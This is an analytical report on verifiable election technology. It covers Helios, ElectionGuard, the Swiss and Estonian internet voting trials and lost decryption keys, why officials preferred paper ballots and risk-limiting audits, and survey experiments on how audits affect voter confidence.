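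Voters' dislike doesn't seem to explain this. Haney and colleagues report that voters in all four US towns had few difficulties, and many said the systems increased their confidence in the election. Some were confused about what the technology did, or saw no need for it because they already trusted their local officials. But in laboratory studies of Scantegrity II and of Prêt à Voter, the design behind vVote, participants had trouble casting votes and seemed unlikely to check them. The towns had held public meetings, let people practise and handed out plain-language guides. A large county might find it hard to give every voter that much help.

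### Universities and associations

Private organisations were quicker to use verifiable systems for binding elections. UCLouvain, a Belgian university, elected its president in 2009 using Helios, which runs in a web browser. Haney and colleagues describe this election as a trial. Later usability studies found Helios's verification slow, complicated and easy to get wrong, but other organisations still used it.

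The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic association for cryptographers, was among them. Its board had discussed replacing postal ballots since 2007. In 2010 its members, the people best able to judge the mathematics, voted to adopt Helios for electing their board. The motion (IACR, 2010) also required the association to state publicly that it was not endorsing Helios, or any other remote voting system, for public elections.

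In 2025 the association held an election for three directors and four officers, with voting scheduled from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). Three members of the election committee served as trustees, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result. One of them, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key. The association said this made it technically impossible to obtain the result (quoted in Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, 2025).

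The election failed without anyone having to cheat, and the encrypted ballots were intact. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

The association immediately started a new election. It changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and promised clearer written procedures. Turner reports for the technology news site DIGIT that Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

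Suppose each of three trustees has an independent 1% chance of losing a key. If all three keys are needed, the chance of losing the election result is about 3%. If any two are enough, the result is lost only when at least two trustees lose their keys, and the chance falls to about 0.03%.

The change weakens secrecy, because two dishonest trustees can now read individual ballots without the third, though they still can't fake the total. For a professional association, a void election is probably a more realistic danger than collusion. A national election might need more trustees, from rival parties, so that it could survive a few lost keys without making collusion easy.

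### Switzerland

Swiss voters normally vote on paper, often by post, but citizens abroad may receive or return their papers too late. Internet voting is meant partly to solve this. The Canton of Basel-Stadt, for example, says it offered internet voting to voters abroad from 2009 to 2019 and again from June 2023.

The interruption followed the 2019 discovery of the false proofs. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* record that in June 2019 the government gave up its plan to make internet voting a regular voting method, and that in December 2020 it decided to let cantons hold limited trials again with fully verifiable systems. New ordinances took effect on 1 July 2022, and three cantons resumed trials with the vote of 18 June 2023.

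Switzerland allowed online voting only with verification, whereas officials in the American pilots could drop verification without affecting the election.

Swiss online voters still check their choices against a sheet of codes they receive by mail, to confirm that their computer submitted what they intended and that the system recorded it. Checking the proofs of the count is mainly a job for auditors, which makes the system less open than one with a public bulletin board from which anyone can recompute the total.

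Five cantons used the system in the national votes of 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026).

| Canton | Electronic votes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| St Gallen | 16,740 | Voters abroad and in 66 of 75 municipalities |
| Neuchâtel | 9,755 | 19,115 people had registered |
| Graubünden | 6,956 | 10,595 people had registered |
| Lucerne | About 1,850 | About 7,072 voters abroad |
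| Thurgau | – | Voters abroad and in five municipalities, almost a third of the electorate |

The four published figures add up to about 35,300 votes. Neuchâtel was offering internet voting for the first time since 2019. Graubünden plans to extend it from 28 municipalities to 48 starting in February 2027, which would cover about 66% of its electorate. Lucerne plans to include six municipalities in 2028. These are all officially still trials. The federal licences for St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau cover only part of the electorate and run until June 2027.

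### The votes Basel-Stadt couldn't open

The expansion came even though a sixth canton, Basel-Stadt, had lost every vote in an electronic ballot box eight months earlier. On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote, the canton told the Federal Chancellery that it might be unable to decrypt its electronic votes. It never managed to, and 2,048 votes went uncounted.

The problem was three USB sticks that held codes for opening the ballot box. A government spokesman told Swissinfo (*E-Voting-Debakel in Basel*) that all three had the correct code but none worked. About 10,300 voters abroad and 30 voters with disabilities had been entitled to vote online. One woman abroad asked for another way to vote when she heard of the problem, but the canton told her it was too late.

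The missing votes were too few to change the national results. Even so, the Federal Chancellery acknowledged that the canton had violated these voters' political rights, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026). The canton's government agreed on 17 March, when it upheld a complaint from one of them. She appealed for a further ruling that officials had been careless, but Switzerland's highest court refused to hear the case because she had already won.

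Nobody has yet established why the sticks failed. The Chancellery traced the problem to how people handled the PIN-protected sticks and didn't rule out human error. Prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of electoral fraud, according to SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*. In Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a security researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the Swiss system suggests that the sticks held the electoral board's passwords. Those passwords are at least 24 characters long, so guessing them isn't feasible, and the system erases its own copy after creating the key. He suspects that somebody deliberately entered the wrong PIN until the sticks wiped themselves. This is speculation, and somebody entering the wrong PIN by mistake could have had the same effect. When Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) appeared in September, the cantons were still waiting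 for the results of Basel-Stadt's external investigation.

The failure also shows the limits of the calculation for the IACR. Spare keys make a loss unlikely only if they fail independently. Three sticks of the same kind that one office stores and handles in the same way can all fail for the same reason.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trial until the end of 2026 and dropped a plan to open internet voting to 30% of its electorate. The other cantons carried on. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau had reviewed their procedures by 17 April, and the Chancellery authorised them to use the system in June. In 2019, by contrast, flaws that nobody was known to have exploited helped stop internet voting across the country for four years. The difference is understandable, because a flaw in the system's proofs would have affected every canton using it, while officials could treat the lost codes as one canton's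 mistake. But the voters in Basel-Stadt would have been better off with a postal ballot, even though nobody could have verified it cryptographically.

### Estonia and voting by phone

*A Trust-Centric Approach To Quantifying Maturity and Security in Internet Voting Protocols* (Barański, Biedermann and Ellul, 2024) identifies Estonia as the first country to hold a legally binding election with internet voting, in 2005. Estonia has used internet voting ever since, and more than half of the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast online, a far larger share than in any other country.

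Estonians can check their encrypted votes with a phone, but Estonia added this option years after it started voting online, so verifiability wasn't why the country adopted internet voting. As in Switzerland, the proofs that officials counted the votes properly go mainly to auditors. Estonia's experience is therefore strong evidence that a country can keep voting online for two decades, but weaker evidence about elections that any member of the public can check from end to end.

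A newer project, VoteSecure, is meant to bring end-to-end checks to voting by phone. Its developers released it as free software in November 2025. Like ElectionGuard, it is a set of components that a vendor has to build into a complete voting system before an election office can use it.

### Did paper keep cryptography out?

In the three ElectionGuard towns, voters had paper ballots and the cryptographic system remained a pilot. Verifiable systems have lasted longer in online elections, where there is no paper to recount. The IACR has used Helios since 2010, and Swiss cantons are expanding their trials despite two serious setbacks. One possible explanation is that a cryptographic proof gives officials a second reason to believe the result when they can recount paper, but may be the only good evidence they have when they can't.

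Takoma Park fits this pattern less well, since it had paper ballots and still used Scantegrity II in two binding elections. But it is one small city, and the system's designers were closely involved. Victoria's vVote fits even less well. Its voters had no ordinary paper ballot that could replace the electronic record, yet Victoria stopped using the system after one state election.

The places where verifiable voting lasted also had paper ballots. The IACR already had a postal ballot when it chose Helios, and most Swiss voters still use paper. Whether verifiable voting lasts seems to depend on how well paper works for the particular people voting. For example, a postal ballot is little use to a Swiss citizen abroad if it arrives after the count.

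A lack of paper doesn't guarantee good verification either, as the weaker checks for online voters in France show. Switzerland has stronger checks because its government made them a condition of restarting the trials. The IACR had no such rule, but its voters were cryptographers. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the lack of paper and how much from someone in charge insisting on proof.

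## Why did most election officials not adopt it?

Election offices rarely publish their reasons for not adopting a technology, so most explanations come from people who design, study or advise on voting systems. They say officials didn't adopt end-to-end verifiable voting because the mathematics was difficult, it burdened voters and officials, it provided no remedy when a check failed, it didn't address what doubters worried about, it wasn't certified, and it had to compete with paper. These reasons are all plausible, but some states adopted risk-limiting audits over the same years, and those are also unfamiliar and mathematical. A good explanation has to account for the difference.

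### What 33 experts told NIST

The study by Haney and colleagues at NIST is the closest thing to a survey of people who influence these decisions. Between March and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 33 US specialists: nine in cybersecurity, nine in elections generally, eight in accessibility and seven in usability. Ten had worked in election administration. The interviews began with open questions about threats to voters' trust. Only 11 people brought up end-to-end verifiable voting before the interviewers did, and six of those were cybersecurity experts.

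The interviewers then asked everyone to describe the technology. Twenty-two people, including all nine cybersecurity experts, gave a reasonable description, though mentioning any one of the three stages of verification was enough. Five others got part of it wrong. Four people misunderstood how the systems protect ballot secrecy, and two thought the term meant only tracking a ballot's progress. Three said they knew too little to try.

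Six of the nine cybersecurity experts doubted that the technology would be effective or practical. The usability experts were largely negative, and the other two groups were split. The doubts were about voters, officials and money, and about whether proofs change anyone's mind. One cybersecurity expert said, "You can't create voter confidence with math." Nobody questioned the strength of the technology's security.

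The supporters also had serious arguments. One said that voters now have to trust administrators to run audits properly and maintain the counting machines, whereas a proof lets voters check. Another wanted officials to show voters evidence instead of assuring them that good people are in charge. Several liked that universities, newspapers and political groups could each write a verifier, so voters could consult whichever one they trusted. People who knew the ElectionGuard pilots said that the system had not disrupted the polling place, and that explaining it to voters for two minutes after they voted greatly increased their trust.

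Even some supporters had lowered their expectations. The expert who complained about having to trust administrators no longer believed that voters could check a ballot's whole path at scale, but still wanted to use parts of the technology to secure the count.

The study included no sitting election officials because 2024 was a presidential election year and the agency paying for the research had set a short deadline. This is a large gap. The researchers also found participants through their own contacts and through recommendations, so the "six of nine" figure can't be generalized to the profession.

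### Can citizens follow the check?

The clearest official objection comes from Germany, which had used electronic voting machines since the 1999 European election, according to its Federal Returning Officer. In the 2005 federal election, some constituencies used machines made by the Dutch company Nedap, which stored votes only in electronic memory. Two voters complained, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that every citizen must be able to check the central steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". The judges reasoned that elections are a joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is also a job for citizens.

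The interior ministry argued that nobody could expect the public to verify every technical detail. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that better technical security would make the machines more complex, so even fewer people could examine them. The court's press release, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), explains that official testing cannot make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves. The judges let the 2005 result stand because nothing indicated that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them.

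The court did not ban cryptographic voting, though people sometimes read its ruling that way. In Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), for example, one speaker says that German law allows no voting technology the average German couldn't understand, and that this rules out adding up encrypted votes. The court allowed machines that also record votes in some other way, and expressly left open whether "other technical possibilities" might satisfy the constitution. On the day of the ruling, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology claimed in *Bingo Voting Increases Security of Voting Machines* (2009) that its own verifiable system did satisfy it. One of the two technical experts at the court's hearing came from the institute that developed the system.

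The developers' claim is hard to accept for a system without paper. Maria can compare two confirmation codes without any special knowledge, but to see why a match means that her vote is in the total, she has to follow the mathematics or trust someone who does. The court wanted citizens to be able to retrace the steps themselves. If a verifiable system also kept paper ballots, it would probably pass because of the paper.

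Supporters reply that people board aeroplanes without knowing how engineers make them safe. Haney and colleagues doubt the comparison, since passengers at least understand what an aeroplane does. A better reply may be that voters can choose their experts. A party that distrusts the election office can hire its own cryptographer to check the count, which it couldn't do if one official counted in private. But this requires enough willing experts, and according to Security Cryptography Whatever, too few people have the knowledge, interest and time to run such checks.

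The ruling explains why Germany gave up its paperless machines, but not what happened in the United States, which has no comparable rule. Switzerland and Estonia both let people vote with cryptography that few voters understand. For the US, more relevant evidence comes from one of NIST's general election experts, who had often discussed the subject with officials and said they won't use a system they can't understand and explain.

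### Trouble for voters

*Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2014) reports a Rice University experiment in which 37 people in Houston each voted with Helios, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II. The ballot had 21 contests and six propositions, and participants had a list of the votes to cast.

Participants successfully cast only 58% of the ballots, whereas many other voting systems the laboratory had tested reached 100%. Many participants believed they had voted when they hadn't. With Helios, a voter could encrypt her ballot and stop before logging in to submit it. With the two paper systems, she could fill in the ballot and never scan it. Participants did mark their choices accurately, with mistakes on only five of the 111 ballots.

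Checking a vote afterwards went worse, even though the researchers had told everyone in advance that they would have to do it. With Helios, 43% managed some kind of check, but half of those had not recorded the tracking code that identified their ballot. With Scantegrity II, 38% managed a check. People using that system were asked to copy 27 codes by hand. Nine tried to copy them all, and one got them all right.

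Those low checking rates matter less than they seem. If 38% of voters really checked their ballots, someone who altered ten would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected. The ballots that voters never cast are a much bigger problem, because no cryptographic proof can count them. Miscopied codes are another, since each can lead a voter to report an error that never happened.

One experiment is limited evidence. The researchers tested their own mock-ups of Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II, built from published papers and the designers' advice, and they didn't test the ballot challenge. They thought better design could overcome the flaws, for example by printing codes automatically and giving instructions when people need them. They also noted that the published papers specified the security well but left out many details of what a voter sees, so a county clerk who wanted such a system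 would have had to invent those details.

Voters at the real elections reported few difficulties. Poll workers were there to help, and Takoma Park's ballot was far shorter than the one in Houston. Haney and colleagues add that the number of visits to the lookup sites in the ElectionGuard elections suggests a fair number of people checked their ballots, though they give no percentage.

Still, exit interviews could miss the worst failure seen in the laboratory, because people who wrongly believe they have voted won't complain. To catch it, officials would have to compare the number of people who signed in with the number of ballots cast. Part of the improvement may also have come from asking voters to do less. In Idaho, for example, voters apparently had no ballot challenge.

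Accessibility is harder to fix. Since 2002, US law has required voting systems that let people with disabilities vote privately and independently. *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (Quesenbery and Baumeister, 2024), a draft review of the research, describes more than 20 years of conflict between accessible voting and secure elections, with no clear resolution. Several of NIST's experts said that a blind voter can't use a confirmation code printed on paper. Some supporters hope that verification will eventually make it safer for disabled voters and citizens abroad to return ballots electronically. But those voters need a system without paper, and many security experts will accept the cryptography only if paper backs it up.

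### Trouble for officials

Trustees need skills that few people have. When UCLouvain elected its president with Helios in 2009, it chose trustees from different groups at the university, including students and administrative staff, so that they would be unlikely to collude. *Every Vote Counts* (Hao, Kreeger and colleagues, 2014) reports that these trustees lacked the expertise to create their keys, so outside experts did it for them. The organisers bought new laptops, removed the hard disks, disabled the wireless cards and started the machines from CDs. A notary then kept a backup of every private key. The backup made it harder to lose the result, but it also gave one person everything needed to read the ballots.

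Hao and colleagues suspected that reliance on trustees was a key obstacle to adoption, and designed a system that has none. It hides each vote behind a secret number, chosen so that all the secret numbers together add up to zero. Suppose the machine gives three ballots the numbers 2, 3 and 5. It multiplies each by the sum of the numbers before it minus the sum of the numbers after it:

- 2 × (0 − 8) = −16
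- 3 × (2 − 5) = −9
- 5 × (5 − 0) = 25

Each result, used as an exponent, disguises one vote. Multiplying the encrypted votes adds the exponents, which sum to zero (−16 − 9 + 25 = 0), so the disguises cancel and only the total remains. Anyone can do this calculation without a key. If a ballot goes missing, the numbers no longer cancel, and the machine has to publish extra data and proofs to repair the count. A dishonest machine that keeps the secret numbers can also read every vote. The design removes a burden from officials, but they would still need new machines and have to explain them.

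### What happens after a failed check?

A failed check can show that something is wrong without showing what happened or how to repair it. A NIST cybersecurity expert who supported the technology stressed that it detects problems but does not prevent them.

Suppose 50,000 people vote, the winner leads by 300, and 5% of voters look up their codes. Twenty of them report that their ballots are missing. If the reports are true and these voters are typical, about 400 ballots are missing, which is more than the margin. But 20 mistaken or dishonest voters could cast the same doubt on an election with no missing ballots. Officials have to decide whether the reports are true. If they are, and there is no paper record, officials may have to hold the election again.

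Experts in the NIST interviews worried about both possibilities. One feared that a relatively small error would make the whole election look compromised and reduce confidence in procedures that were flawed but fundamentally sound. Another imagined many people misremembering how they had voted and blaming the system. Haney and colleagues write that the cybersecurity community has not yet solved dispute resolution.

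Designers have solved parts of this problem. Scantegrity II's hidden codes make false reports easier to spot, and officials using any system can keep paper ballots and count those if the checks fail. The supporter who stressed the limits of detection also said "I will claim that knowledge is power" and rejected the idea that voters are better off not knowing.

That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather not find out about errors, but officials still have to decide what to do once an error is found. With a risk-limiting audit, they know in advance that the remedy is a full hand count. I expect having a predetermined remedy to matter to the official who certifies the result, but nobody has published a case in which an election office rejected a verifiable system for lacking one.

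### Does it answer the doubts people have?

Several of NIST's experts thought the technology solves the wrong problem. In their view, most voters already believe their own votes were counted correctly, and the doubters worry about votes cast by ineligible people. The proofs cannot show whether voters were eligible. An accessibility expert said that adding end-to-end verification to existing systems only "makes computer scientists feel better".

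Supporters answered that the technology could still help people whose doubts are about how ballots are cast and counted. A ballot challenge, for example, tests whether a machine has changed a voter's choices. Several Texas voters alleged in 2018 that paperless eSlate machines had done this, according to The Parallax's *Open source the secret sauce in secure, affordable voting tech*.

Some experts also warned that telling voters about extra security can alarm them. At one pilot, the handout avoided the words "encryption" and "security" and just described what voters could do.

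### Certification and the market

Under VVSG 2.0, the US voting system guidelines that took effect in 2021, a manufacturer can make a system software independent with either paper records or end-to-end cryptography. A cryptographic system must use an approved protocol, and independent evaluators must examine the manufacturer's implementation. But Haney and colleagues report that no technical specifications or evaluation procedures exist yet for such systems, so a manufacturer cannot get one certified on the basis of its cryptography.

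Government agencies discussed how to fill this gap at a workshop in 2022. NIST's voting specialists expected this to take substantial effort because existing systems use non-standard cryptography, specialists would have to review every protocol, and evaluators would have to look for errors that could expose votes or make the software untrustworthy. Election specialists on the panels wanted more thought about usability, staffing and voters' reactions before anyone spent much on technical rules. NIST's interview study was partly a response to these concerns.

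The market is circular in the same way. Manufacturers wait for officials to ask for verifiable systems, while officials hesitate to try something relatively unproven. New equipment is also expensive to develop, even without cryptography. When Ben Adida, the creator of Helios, set out to build a simple voting machine in 2018, he hoped to raise tens of millions of dollars over several years. San Francisco had about $300,000 for its own project, according to The Parallax.

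Supporters propose that officials start small by adding verification to a paper system they already own, as they did in the ElectionGuard pilots, and using the paper ballots to determine the result. The federal guidelines are voluntary, so the missing procedure doesn't make adoption impossible.

It is also too recent to fully explain the low adoption. Takoma Park used Scantegrity II in 2009, twelve years before VVSG 2.0, and hardly any other jurisdictions followed. The procedure may be missing partly because officials showed too little interest to make writing one seem worthwhile. Travis County's experience with STAR-Vote is better evidence of a failure by manufacturers, because the county wanted to buy the complete system and couldn't find anyone to supply it.

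### Paper was already there

An official whose county uses paper ballots can start ballot-polling audits without changing anything for voters. She needs a ballot manifest, dice, a published program and people to read ballots. If the pilot goes badly, she can stop without affecting the election. End-to-end verification, by contrast, changes the voting process. It requires new software or machines, trustees, a public website, and an explanation for every voter who asks what the code is for.

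This helps to explain why officials kept asking one of NIST's experts what problem end-to-end verification would solve for them. The expert thought designers should make clear that a county can add verification to the machines it owns. ElectionGuard's designers tried to do that. But officials have to pay for the addition, and it is worth less to them the better the paper system works.

A university department that voted without paper showed the same preference for familiar tools. *Phrase-Verified Voting* (2021) describes how the department wanted stronger evidence than it would get by having everyone email their votes to a trusted person. It considered Helios, which it acknowledged was secure and fairly easy to use, but chose to build on an online form that the faculty already knew how to use and administer. Its four concerns about Helios included its complexity and the need to introduce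 people to a new system. A department isn't an election office, but this is one of the few cases where people who rejected a verifiable system wrote down their reasons.

### Ben Adida's route to paper ballots

Adida, one of the best-known advocates of cryptographic voting, went on to make equipment for paper ballots, but that may be weaker evidence against cryptographic voting than it seems. In his blog post *Responding to Ronald* (2007), he defended cryptographic audits against a critic and called hand-counted paper ballots "completely unworkable in large precincts". He then released Helios.

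Ten years later, Adida still thought officials had neglected the technology. In his slides for a January 2017 talk, *The Paper Ballot is Not Enough*, he complained that people had ignored end-to-end verifiable voting "for too long in favor of paper alone". He used the example of Michigan's 2016 presidential vote, where a candidate asked for a recount after a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point. In the talk's abstract, he wrote that he wanted people to challenge results because of hard evidence that something was wrong, not just because the race was close. He proposed combining paper with end-to-end records.

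In 2018 he launched VotingWorks, a non-profit that makes paper-ballot equipment and audit software. According to The Parallax, he said he did so because machines without paper left officials with nothing to go back to if something went wrong, and manufacturers hadn't caught up as he had always assumed they would. He said Helios was best suited to closed elections, such as those for student governments or company boards. His new machines would use paper, run open-source software on ordinary hardware and be easy to audit.

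He gave no reason there for leaving out the cryptography. This was not a reversal, since in 2007 he had objected to counting paper by hand, not to paper itself, and in 2017 he wanted both. His choice shows at most that someone who understood end-to-end verification as well as anyone, and wanted to improve public elections quickly, began with paper and audits.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

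The table ranks the causes by how strong the evidence is that each influenced officials' choices. A real problem can rank low if there is little sign that it changed anyone's decision.

| Rank | Cause | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper and audits fit existing practice better | Several states require audits, while verifiable voting has stayed in pilots; officials ask what it would add | Few officials have given their reasons publicly |
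| 2 | No certification route and a weak market | The evaluation procedure does not exist; no company offered the complete STAR-Vote | Partly a result of low demand, and the guidelines date only from 2021 |
| 3 | Officials and citizens can't follow the proofs | The German ruling; experts' accounts of what officials say | The ruling covers one country and concerned paperless machines |
| 4 | A failed check offers no remedy | Supporters and critics both acknowledge the problem | No known case of an office refusing for this reason |
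| 5 | The systems are hard to use | Only 58% of ballots cast in the laboratory | Voters did much better at real elections |
| 6 | They address the wrong doubts | Experts' opinions | Audits don't address those doubts either |

This ranking is based mainly on the comparison with audits. A risk-limiting audit can't detect an ineligible voter, yet seven states require one, so that weakness alone doesn't stop officials from adopting a check. Few voters could explain the statistics behind BRAVO either. But they can watch someone hold up a ballot and read it, and they can understand a full hand count, so they have to take less on trust with an audit.

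The top two places in the ranking are the least certain. Audits have also spread slowly, and some of the gap may reflect how slowly election offices change. Interviews with sitting officials, including some who considered a verifiable system and declined, could easily reverse the order. If the ranking is right, a federal evaluation procedure would bring in few new users by itself, because most counties would still have paper ballots and a cheaper way to check them.

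## Do proofs, audits and observers persuade people who doubt a result?

Risk-limiting audits have spread further than cryptographic voting, but their spread doesn't show that they reassure people, because an audit can find errors without changing what anyone believes. To measure the effect on belief, researchers randomly choose who hears about a check, then compare those people's confidence with that of people who weren't told. Most of these experiments have tested audits or messages from officials, so there is much less evidence of this kind about cryptographic proofs or election observers.

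### Telling voters about an audit

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports survey experiments with 2,000 Americans from the polling firm YouGov. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two further groups read that the audit's count had differed from the original, by 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

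Merely hearing about the audit made no measurable difference. People who also learned the size of the discrepancy were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, by 0.06 on the study's scale for the small discrepancy and 0.055 for the large one. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, and which message people read explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers. None of the messages measurably raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

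Participants, who had not been told the margin of victory, reacted to a 1% discrepancy much as they did to one of 0.02%. That would be sensible in a landslide, but in a race as close as Georgia's in 2020, a 1% discrepancy could have changed the winner.

In the second experiment, people repeatedly chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. They cared most about whether the county published its audit results. They preferred audits of 10% of the votes to audits of 1%, but the number of discrepancies the auditors had found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference. Outside contractors inspired more confidence than election officials, except among Democrats. Jaffe and colleagues link that exception to the partisan reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin after 2020.

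*Trust in the Count* (Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues), a later version of the study, also concludes that how officials conduct an audit matters more to voters than what it finds. This is good news for officials who worry about reporting small errors. But it also means that a well-publicised audit with no valid stopping rule might reassure people as much as a real risk-limiting audit does.

Showing people how an audit works seems to raise their confidence more than just mentioning one. In *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings*, the Elections Group, which advises election offices, describes an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans shortly before the 2024 election. Some saw a graphic about a real audit and others saw one about recycling. The audit graphics raised confidence in elections in the place that had held the audit, especially when they explained the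 process step by step. They didn't raise confidence in elections anywhere else, including the participants' own area. The summary gives no effect sizes.

In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) tested two formats for presenting audits on 2,439 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, and others saw an interactive site with audit results and ballot images from Leon County. They conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the format matters.

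### Small samples look suspicious

A risk-limiting audit may be less convincing because it is so efficient. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) reports a survey of 105 people living in the United States. Participants read about an imaginary election with around three million voters and a winning margin of up to 20 points. When told that officials would conduct a risk-limiting audit, 70% said it would increase their confidence in the result.

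Next, the researchers asked how many ballots the auditors should check. The median answer was 6.9% of all ballots, or about 200,000. The audits actually needed between 51 and 2,372. When participants learned the real number, the share who said the audit would increase their confidence fell to 44%, while 45% said it wouldn't, up from 17%. The drop was steepest among the 23 Republicans. Twenty had expected the audit to reassure them, but only nine still did.

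The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked twice. The description also said the auditors were "99% certain that the election outcome is correct", a misreading of the risk limit that Lindeman and Stark warn against. Still, nearly everyone who ended up with a negative view said the sample was too small, so the sample size probably caused much of the change.

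Dalela and colleagues suggest that officials check more ballots than the statistics require, or audit each area separately, which makes the total sample larger. They also found that people would be more confident if a published scientific method, independent experts or an agreement among all the parties determined the sample size. Such an agreement would cost little and is best reached before anyone knows who has lost.

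### Does the effect last?

General messages about election security have had larger effects than mentions of an audit, at least in surveys. In *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026), some of the 4,538 participants watched a video in which Stephen Richer, then the official in charge of voter records in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county protects its count. Trust in Maricopa's count rose by about 0.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, while trust in elections elsewhere barely moved. A similar message about Texas had raised trust in that state's elections by about 0.21.

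Outside a survey, people can ignore the message. During the 2024 campaign, researchers identified roughly 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust election officials, and randomly chose about half to receive videos, texts, television spots and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. A month later, they surveyed about 6,400 of the voters. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports no increase in general confidence and perhaps a small increase in confidence in voting by mail. The campaign may have failed because people paid little attention or because sceptics are harder to persuade than the average survey participant, but the experiment can't show which.

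Even attentive viewers may not stay persuaded. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* summarises an experiment in which security videos raised trust even when unverified fraud claims followed them, but the effect was gone a week later. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* reports an experiment after the 2018 midterms in which such claims lowered confidence, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources didn't measurably restore it. A single announcement that an audit confirmed the result is therefore unlikely to outweigh months of fraud claims from a candidate people trust.

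### People who chose to check

The evidence on cryptographic voting is more favourable but weaker. Some voters in the Scantegrity and ElectionGuard elections said the systems increased their confidence. Haney and colleagues mention others who were pleased that local officials were "keeping up with the times". But everyone in these elections used the new system, so there was no comparison group, and the voters' answers are a poor guide to how someone who believed the election was rigged would react.

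Only around one in twenty Estonian internet voters used a phone to check their vote in the elections from 2013 to 2019. Mihkel Solvak's 2020 study *Does Vote Verification Work* examined who checks and how checking relates to confidence. Because Estonians choose whether to check, those who do may be unusually interested in technology or unusually worried, so a difference in confidence between them and other voters could have existed before they checked. Self-selection could also affect UC San Diego's finding that two-hour tours of Maricopa's election facility increased trust, especially among sceptics, because the sceptics who take a tour may be more open-minded than those who stay at home.

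An election office could get better evidence by sending a reminder to a random half of its voters and surveying both halves afterwards. The reminder would make more people check, and any difference between the halves would come from the reminder.

### Winning and losing in 2026

Supporting the winner seems to affect confidence more than any of these messages. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans a month before the November 2026 midterms (*Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.*, 2026) and again just after the Democrats won them (*Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, 2026). The table shows the share of each party's voters who were very or somewhat confident that officials would count votes, or had counted them, as voters intended.

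| Voters and type of ballot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic, in person | 81% | 97% |
| Republican, in person | 84% | 76% |
| Democratic, by mail | 64% | 94% |
| Republican, by mail | 42% | 44% |

Democrats' confidence in mail ballots rose by 30 points in about six weeks, although election offices had not changed how they count them. Winning is probably a large part of the explanation, though some Democrats may also have felt relieved that the interference they feared hadn't changed the result. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the first asked registered voters what they expected and the second asked people who said they had voted.

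After the election, 83% of voters said that officials had run it well across the country, including 97% of those who backed Democratic House candidates and 63% of those who backed Republicans. Confidence had been lower earlier in the year. KPBS (2026) reports that in a survey of 11,406 eligible voters that finished in January, 60% expected an accurate national count, compared with 77% just after the 2024 election.

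Doubt has also grown among Democrats and eased among Republicans. Boston 25 News' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports an October poll on confidence in an accurate count. The share of Democrats with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence had fallen from 75% in 2022 to 55%, while the share of Republicans had risen from 26% to 38%. Many Democrats worried about what President Trump might do to the election, which an audit of the counting machines doesn't address.

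### Georgia's hand count

Georgia's hand count in November 2020 covered every ballot, which should have satisfied even the 12 participants in the Copenhagen study who wanted auditors to check them all. It found that four counties had left nearly 6,000 ballots out of their first totals because staff had failed to scan them or upload their results. Adding these ballots reduced Biden's lead by about 1,400 votes. The hand count put his lead at 12,284 votes, about 500 fewer than the machines' corrected figure, a difference of about 0.01% of the votes cast.

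The officials who had to act on this evidence accepted it. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, had supported Trump but certified Biden's win on 20 November. Judges rejected the legal challenges. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) later found that the vote count was accurate nationwide (*Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*).

Trump still rejected Biden's win in Georgia after an audit and a machine recount had confirmed it. In January 2021, he phoned Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's lead in the recount. Later that year, the Center for Election Innovation & Research (2021) commissioned a national survey that included 781 Republicans and Trump voters. Many of them still didn't trust the 2020 results, even though almost 95% of American ballots had been on paper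 that officials could audit.

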